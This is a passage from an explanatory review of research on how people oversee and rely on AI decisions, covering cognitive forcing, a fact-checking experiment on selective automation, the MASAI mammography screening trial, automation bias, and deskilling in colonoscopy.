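The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its output. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that included this one, making people wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. It found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, mostly among people who enjoy demanding thought. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best.

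In the newer study *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who made their own judgment first were less likely to copy a misleading recommendation, and their advantage was mainly in cases where the AI was wrong. Another newer study, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found no significant overall gain from delaying the AI's advice. When people could choose whether to request the advice, those who didn't made fewer errors when the AI was wrong but more when it was right. Those who requested it were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically.

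Deciding first also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. A refund clerk who works out every refund before opening the AI's draft has already done most of the job, so the draft only provides a second opinion and saves some typing.

A less demanding check is to have people answer one question about the AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

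Identifying an assumption reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase reported mental effort. But users found the "what if" question more helpful, so a designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the less effective version. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that combining the two questions may be ineffective or even harmful.

Forcing people to think doesn't always make them less susceptible to biased AI advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three methods of making them think failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

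**Explanations** help under narrower conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also treats checking as a choice that weighs effort against benefit. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance in its five studies (731 participants in total) only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Highlighting the delivery date in an order record could therefore help the clerk, but a paragraph of reasoning probably would not if checking it took as long as working out the refund.

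Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, even wrong ones, according to work cited in *AI Watchdog*.

Accountability means that people have to answer for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with it. Skitka found that students who felt relieved of responsibility made more errors, which is consistent with this but is only a correlation. The likely drawback of accountability is excessive caution. A clerk who has to answer for every bad refund, but not for delays, has a reason to redo good drafts as well as bad ones.

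**Paying for accuracy** has produced mixed results. The bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment had no effect, possibly because it was small and only one worker in ten would receive it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus did not improve overall accuracy among people working without AI help, but it raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the cases that the AI got wrong. Extra motivation may therefore help people most where the AI is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers when advice was available, but still almost never admitted that they didn't know.

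*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found the largest effect. Participants relied on the AI's advice about 51% of the time with no bonus, 13% with a bonus on every case and 20% with a bonus on selected cases. Both bonuses also made people rely less on the AI where it was better than they were. The selective bonus still improved the combined performance of people and AI, because people relied on the AI 45% of the time in the cases without a bonus. To choose the bonus cases well, an employer needs some idea of where people do better than the AI, and could instead use that knowledge to send people only the cases they handle better.

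## Fact-checkers under five divisions of labour

An employer that wants to send people only the cases they handle better than the AI must identify those cases in advance. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) derived a rule for identifying them and tested it on people who checked facts with an AI's help. Their August 2026 revision also estimates how the results would change with a newer AI model.

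### When to automate

In the experiment, an AI gives each statement a probability, x, that it is true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements with x = 0.7 are true. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. They can also use their own knowledge and search the web, so V(x) reflects everything they do with the AI's estimate, including ignoring it.

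Working alone, the AI does best by labelling a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when it is below. A "true" label is right with probability x and a "false" label with probability 1 − x, so the AI's accuracy is the larger of the two, max(x, 1 − x). The number of correct answers is highest when the AI decides every case where max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x) and a person decides the rest.

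For example, at x = 0.81 the AI alone is right 81% of the time, while a person who sees the estimate is right 79% of the time, so the AI should decide. At x = 0.57, the AI alone is right 57% of the time and the person 64%, so the person should decide.

If people weighed evidence perfectly, the rule would never leave a case to the AI alone. They could always copy the AI's answer, so they would be at least as accurate as it is, and more accurate whenever they had useful information it lacked. Automation raises accuracy only because people sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

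The shape of V also determines how much to tell the person. Suppose 42% of the statements in a batch have x = 0.24 and the other 58% have x = 0.81, so about 57% of the batch is true. In the experiment, V was 0.73 at the lower value and 0.79 at the higher one, so people who see each estimate should get about 76% right. People who know only that 57% of the batch is true should get 64% right, because V(0.57) = 0.64. More detail helps here because V is convex (it curves upwards towards both ends). If confident estimates made people much lazier, V could fall at the ends, and withholding some of the AI's information might be better.

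This reasoning assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The assumption fails if the person and the AI know the same things. Someone with all of the AI's information could distinguish the two kinds of statement in the batch without help, and would do much better than 64%.

### What people did with the AI's estimate

To measure V, Agarwal and colleagues ran a first stage in July 2024 with 1,501 US adults from Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person classified 30 statements from a set of 41,969 that annotators had written from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. The estimates came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without web access. Participants could search Google and saw the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

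Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. At x = 0.5, where the AI is no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI alone. Their gains where the AI was uncertain and their losses where it was confident roughly cancelled out.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. But V was still approximately convex, so the loss of effort was too small to justify hiding the AI's estimates.

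### Five ways to divide the work

In September 2024, the researchers recruited 2,000 new participants for the second stage. Each classified eight statements under each of five policies, in random order. The researchers had recorded the policies and the cut-offs for automation in an August 2024 amendment to their study plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They therefore could not have chosen the cut-offs to suit the second-stage results.

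Two of the policies used selective automation, so people decided only the statements on which the AI was unsure. Under one, people saw the AI's estimates and decided the statements with estimates between 0.33 and 0.69. Under the other, they did not see the estimates and decided a narrower range, about 0.40 to 0.67, knowing only that 57% of these statements were true. Under the three-level policy, people decided every statement but saw the AI's estimate only as 24%, 57% or 81%.

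| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement | Statements per hour of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds | 75 |
| People see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds | 81 |
| People see a three-level signal | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds | 81 |
| Selective automation, no estimate shown | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds | 225 |
| Selective automation, estimate shown | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds | 180 |

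The times come from the reported differences between policies, and each statement the AI decided counts as zero seconds. The accuracy figures for selective automation combine people's answers with the AI's calibrated accuracy on the statements it decided.

Both forms of selective automation were more accurate than having people decide everything, and more than doubled throughput. The version with estimates was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so human involvement improved accuracy somewhat. The time saving came from giving people fewer statements to check, since they spent about as long on each one as before.

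When people decided every statement, seeing the AI's estimate raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Under selective automation, it added only 0.2 points, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.44). This is because V is nearly flat in the middle, so someone who learns that x is 0.45 rather than 0.60 gains little, and the AI has already dealt with the statements on which its estimate would have helped most. For every 1,000 statements, showing the estimates took over an hour more of people's time and produced about two more correct answers, so an employer could reasonably choose the simpler version without them.

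Predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of the actual accuracy for all five policies. The largest error was for people alone, who got 68.9% right against a prediction of 67.3%. A likely reason is that the statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people, which breaks the assumption behind V. This error did not change which policies performed best.

### Why people overruled a confident AI

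People might underuse an AI's estimate because they underrate the AI or because they overrate their own information. The fact-checkers' answers suggest that they overrated their own information, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without AI help to estimate how good their own information was. They then looked at how people combined that information with the AI's estimate, and compared this with the result of applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Correcting only the weight people gave to their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting only the weight they gave to the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. Following Bayes' rule exactly would have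 raised it by 2.2 points.

A simpler version of the model gives each source a weight, where 1 is roughly correct if the sources are independent. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own information 1.6. Suppose x is 0.81, so the odds that the statement is true are about 4.3 to 1. A search then turns up evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the statement is false. Proper updating lowers the odds to 1.4 to 1 that it is true. With the fact-checkers' weights, the odds become about 1.8 to 1 that it is false, so the fact-checkers overrule the AI. They would still do so if they corrected only the weight on the AI, but not if they corrected only the weight on their own evidence.

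This result complicates the link between trust and reliance. The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly the right weight, so a questionnaire might have found their trust in it well calibrated, but they still rejected good advice. The experiment included no trust questionnaire to confirm this. The researchers also did not plan the analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

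Professionals may weigh AI advice differently from amateurs. Under the same simple model, radiologists in an earlier study gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.87. They judged their own ability about right but gave the AI far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Two studies with different tasks and AIs are not enough to establish this. If it is right, amateurs would benefit most from learning how often they make mistakes, and professionals from learning how accurate the AI is.

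Exaggerating the AI's estimates so that people follow them more often could slightly reduce accuracy. The researchers considered an AI that reports certainty whenever x is at least 0.75 or at most 0.32. They calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people took these reports at face value, but 73.3% once people learned to discount them, compared with 73.5% for honest estimates.

### When people and the AI know the same things

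The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own assessment. Both came from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the evidence twice, as Moehring explained in an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. Access helped them when the AI was confident and made them less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is best to assign each case to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

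Shared information is also the main objection to basing the design on V alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) accepts that the method is powerful but says its key assumption typically fails when the person and the AI have overlapping information. This was a minor problem in the fact-checking experiment, where people's own answers were only weakly correlated with the AI's estimates (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). People could search the web and the AI could not, which probably kept the overlap low. The overlap would be higher in an office where the clerk and the assistant read the same order record.

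*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models people who ignore this overlap. The best policy in that model is to withhold the AI's estimate when the AI is weak, show it when the AI is somewhat better, and automate once the AI is strong enough. Some distrust can be useful because it offsets the double counting. The paper also recommends training an AI to supply what people lack, which could improve the team's accuracy even if the AI became no more accurate.

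### With a 2026 model

AI models have improved considerably since the experiment, so Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, about 5,000 of the same statements. They used V from the first stage to calculate how each division of labour would perform.

| AI model | AI alone | People decide everything and see the estimate | Selective automation with the estimate | Share sent to people |
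|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Having people decide every statement with the AI's help was slightly better than leaving everything to the AI when the model was GPT-4o, but it is worse with the newer model. A law or publisher's policy that required a person to make every decision would lower accuracy by about 3.4 points and take up those people's time.

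The best design still sends people about one statement in seven, but they add only 0.4 points (before rounding) to what the AI achieves alone. Most of the statements they receive have an x close to 0.33 or 0.69, where people and the AI do about equally well. People would have to review about 20 statements for each additional correct answer with GPT-4o, and about 35 with Sol. For a task like this one, the reasons for keeping people involved are now mostly unrelated to average accuracy, such as a legal duty or the need to catch a rare but very serious mistake. As with Collins's proposal for recruiting, someone also has to keep checking a sample, in this case to confirm that the AI's probabilities are still calibrated.

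Nobody in the experiment worked with Sol, so these figures are calculated on the assumption that people would respond to an estimate from Sol as they did to the same estimate from GPT-4o. With web access, Sol can find many of the pages that people would find, so people may have less to add on the uncertain statements than V implies.

Errors in the answer key make it harder to judge what role remains for people. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that in 12 of them the official label was wrong or ambiguous. If that share held for all its apparent mistakes, Sol's real error rate would be closer to 5% than to 14%, though 20 cases allow only a rough estimate. Some of the statements that the rule sends to people may have no clear answer.

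### Where the rule needs changing

The experiment treated all mistakes as equally harmful. If publishing a false claim did five times as much harm as rejecting a true one, then at x = 0.81 the expected harm would be 0.19 × 5 = 0.95 from labelling the statement true and 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 from labelling it false. The AI should then label it false, even though it is probably true. V doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, so it cannot show whether a person would do better. The method can handle unequal harms, but the employer would have to measure the harm from people's mistakes at each value of x, and might automate quite different cases as a result.

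The task was also unusually simple. Each statement was either true or false and politically neutral, and participants had no reason to want a particular answer. Emails or code written by an assistant can be partly right, and they rarely come with a calibrated probability of being correct. A shop could turn its refund decisions into yes-or-no questions ("Is this refund correct?") and calibrate the assistant's confidence on past requests, but only if it had a reliable record of the right answer to each one.

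People may also behave differently when they know that the AI has withheld a prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided such cases themselves. This partly protected them from the harm of inaccurate predictions, but they made significantly more false-negative errors, missing more conditions that were present. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The fact-checkers did about as well as predicted on the statements they received, but they had been told what share of those statements was true. An employer that sorts cases by risk, as some breast-screening programmes do with mammograms, should therefore tell staff how often the cases they receive are positive.

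### Do other experiments show the same pattern?

The fact-checkers who saw the AI's estimate on every statement did better than people alone (72.3% against 68.9%) but slightly worse than the AI alone (73.3%). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern, on average, across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI help outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

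The loss occurred where the AI was better than people at the task (g = −0.54). Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In an experiment with the same design on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. That judgment mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations they studied, but selective automation removes much of the need for it.

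The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between set options (g = −0.27) and seemed to gain when they created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but far too uncertain to show that dividing the work helps.

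The overall loss may also have depended on older studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise advanced AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. That could have meant the problem was disappearing as AI improved.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same three researchers, suggests otherwise. It covers 420 papers, almost all of them new, on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second result comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies don't test the AI alone. Without the outliers, the effect shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant.

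In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, which fits the fact-checking results. But the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30. The selection of papers is less certain, because the second system agreed with only 83% of the decisions made after reading the full text. It attributed the disagreements to papers it could not open.

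The averages have some clear exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and those who worked with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. The paper attributes this to skill in getting useful answers from the AI, checking them for errors and knowing when to rely on them. The fact-checkers had little chance to use such skills, because the AI gave them only a number and they could not ask what it was based on.

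## One radiologist or two in breast screening

A Swedish trial called MASAI changed the level of supervision in breast cancer screening and then followed the patients for two years. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because even a careful reader misses some cancers. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so the trial tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. With this method a radiologist still reads every mammogram, whereas selective automation leaves some cases to the AI alone.

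### The two groups

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to a control group or an AI group. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues before deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests.

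The radiologists saw the score before they began reading, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. The aim was a "beneficial bias", in which readers would raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists were told to turn these marks on only after finishing their own reading, and to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

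Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results, including those in the last three rows of the table, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| Outcome | One or two radiologists, with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
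| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings than the control group and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. They did about 180 readings per cancer found, compared with about 420 in the control group.

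The 44% reduction is in readings, not hours. According to the trial's first report, as quoted by Springer Medicine, the researchers did not measure the time saved but estimated it by assuming 50 readings an hour. At that pace, the full trial saved about 970 hours. The true saving could be smaller, because radiologists may read more slowly when they know nobody else will read the mammogram, and examining the AI's marks also takes time.

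### Did fewer cancers escape?

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening round or within two years. They are the trial's closest measure of uncaught errors, although some of these tumours would have been too small to see at screening.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% before they started, so they would accept the AI-supported method only if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard reading. With a control rate of 1.76 per 1,000, this margin allows up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

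The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method narrowly passed because the upper end is below 1.20.

The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, but it does not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more (p = 0.41). An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also describes the difference as nonsignificant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* said that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%. There were fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes with AI support (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison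 only as a description.

The evidence for higher sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, is stronger (p = 0.031). Screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI support and 262 of 355 without it. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly clear.

The sensitivity figures need care because the total number of cancers differs between the groups. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have been detected in that time. Finding them early may have spared some women a more advanced cancer, but others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them.

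Hernström and colleagues give some reasons to expect a benefit. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and both groups had the same number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

### Fewer readers and better information

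The trial changed both the number of readers and the information they had. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found by itself, so the AI's scores and marks probably account for the gain. The trial can't show how many cancers were missed because there was no second reader. That would have required a third group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's help. If that group had found many more cancers than the 338, the reduction in work would look less attractive.

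Hernström and colleagues report that in a Spanish study, two readers with AI support found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years. Recalls also rose, from 6.2% to 6.6%. In two other studies they cite, from Sweden and Hungary, adding AI increased detection by only 4–5%. The studies used different AI systems and gave radiologists the information in different ways, so subtracting their results from MASAI's wouldn't isolate the effect of a second reader.

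The AI's ability to rank mammograms helps explain why a single reader was enough for most women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. Two radiologists would still read those mammograms. But only 45% of interval cancers scored 10. A newer version gave a 10 to more of the screen-detected cancers (93.5%) but did no better on interval cancers, so better scoring may not help much with the cancers that radiologists also miss.

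A low score could also make radiologists more likely to miss certain cancers. Radiologists with AI support found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, while the control group found 40. That difference could easily be chance, and a study of earlier mammograms did not find that the AI tends to score such cancers low. Still, a higher overall detection rate could hide a loss of this kind.

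Trust may have changed during the trial, but nobody measured it. Detection was 20% higher with AI support among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Subtracting the early counts from the final ones gives 94 cancers detected with AI support and 59 without it among the last 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and perhaps came to trust it as they saw the test results of women they had recalled. The difference between the early and late results could also be due to chance.

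### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

MASAI shows how the whole arrangement performed, including the cases where the AI was misleading. Other experiments have studied those cases separately. In the best known, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to Sánchez, the researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made 12 of its last 40 suggestions wrong.

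The study compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have graded the same images without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. The last two columns below cover the scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

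| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Brain scans rated normal, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but in the mammogram experiment even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The brain-scan percentages are based on 30 readings per group, so it is partly luck that the very experienced readers' results did not change at all.

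*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found a similar pattern. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation stayed about the same. Lack of skill was part of the problem, since the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of cancers even when the AI's estimate was correct.

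In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a working AI estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images and made substantial errors, none of them planted, on about half. The 28 pathology experts estimated the images alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's advice. The clinical decision depended on whether the percentage was above or below 25, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. On that decision, wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgments and right advice corrected 29 mistakes. The AI therefore did slightly more harm than good on the decision, even though the experts' estimates moved closer to the true percentage on average.

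The 7% rate of automation bias mentioned earlier is those 38 reversals out of all 560 estimates made with AI help. Because that total includes estimates where the AI was right, the rate understates how often wrong advice changed a correct answer. Time pressure made these mistakes larger, with final estimates off by an average of 28 percentage points under a ten-second countdown and 19 without one. More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's estimate.

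### How both results can hold

A method can do serious damage in the cases where the AI is wrong and still be better overall, as the flight-simulator aid was for Skitka's students. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The inexperienced readers' scores imply that they graded about 62% of those 40 correctly. If only 3% of suggestions had been wrong, the same behaviour would have given about 78%. (In practice, they might also have become less careful with a more reliable AI.)

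In MASAI's comparison group, pairs of radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers that came to light within two years. An AI that misleads a radiologist about some cancers can still reduce the total missed if it helps the radiologist find a greater number of others.

Planted errors may exaggerate the harm, because experimenters can attach a wrong suggestion to an image that most readers would get right. An AI's own errors are often on images that people also find difficult. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists made 120 diagnoses with a wrong AI prediction on display. Their diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 cases. Counting all 93 as over-reliance would overstate the problem, because in 81 of them the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without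 AI. The other 12 were changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

The AI in MASAI also gave radiologists a different kind of advice. A score of 10 meant that a mammogram deserved closer attention, not that the woman had cancer. Radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in the whole AI group, so at least 70% of the 3,800 mammograms that scored 10 led to no recall. Even in the top 1% of risk, where their instructions favoured recall, they recalled only 38.9%. They were willing to disagree with a high score. All but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and they all saw the AI's marks only after examining the images themselves.

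The more dangerous error is a low score on a mammogram that shows a cancer, because it may reassure the only radiologist who reads it. The recall figures and the overall detection rate don't show how often radiologists were wrongly reassured. Including a few mammograms with known cancers and low scores in a test session would measure this without putting patients at risk.

### Does supervision without AI get worse?

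A single reader is a safeguard only as long as that person can still find cancers the AI misses. Bainbridge argued that skills fade without use, so working with AI could weaken this ability. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that detects polyps. They then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, The Hospitalist reported. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0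 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but other changes could. Random assignment stopped doctors from choosing the AI for certain patients after its introduction, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Allan Tucker noted that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.

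Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that detection fell most in the centres that had started with the highest rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But centres with unusually high rates in one short period tend to have lower rates in the next anyway, because the high rates were partly luck.

Osmani also doubted that very experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits might have changed instead. An eye-tracking study gives this some support. It found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's box to appear may search less widely when the AI is switched off. Such a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

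van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. The study did not measure whether the other parts improved. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

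The main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
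|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group's detection rate after it was removed differed significantly from the rate before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds of detection up to 24% lower than before. In Poland, the odds fell by about 27%, so the Norwegian data make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, though they cover polyps rather than adenomas.

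Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided detection fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough for their own searching to suffer. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the third phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies then.

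Trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI may exaggerate its benefits if using AI weakens their unaided detection during that period. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for colonoscopy trials. It also applies to MASAI, whose radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Any harm to their unaided reading would have lowered detection in the control group and made AI support look better. A simple check would be to compare the control group's detection rate with the same radiologists' rate before the trial, although this would share the weakness of the Polish comparison.

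## Taking part in an agent's plan or in its execution

An AI agent that books a trip takes a series of actions, so a person can correct its plan before it starts, check each action during execution, or do both. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared these options in an experiment with 248 people from Prolific, who each used an agent for six everyday tasks. One group took part in the planning, one in the execution, one in both and one in neither.

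The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time of the study. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as searching for flights. People in the planning groups could add, delete, edit or split steps. People in the execution groups saw each action before the agent took it and could approve, comment on or replace it. All actions ran in a simulation, so the agent spent no real money.

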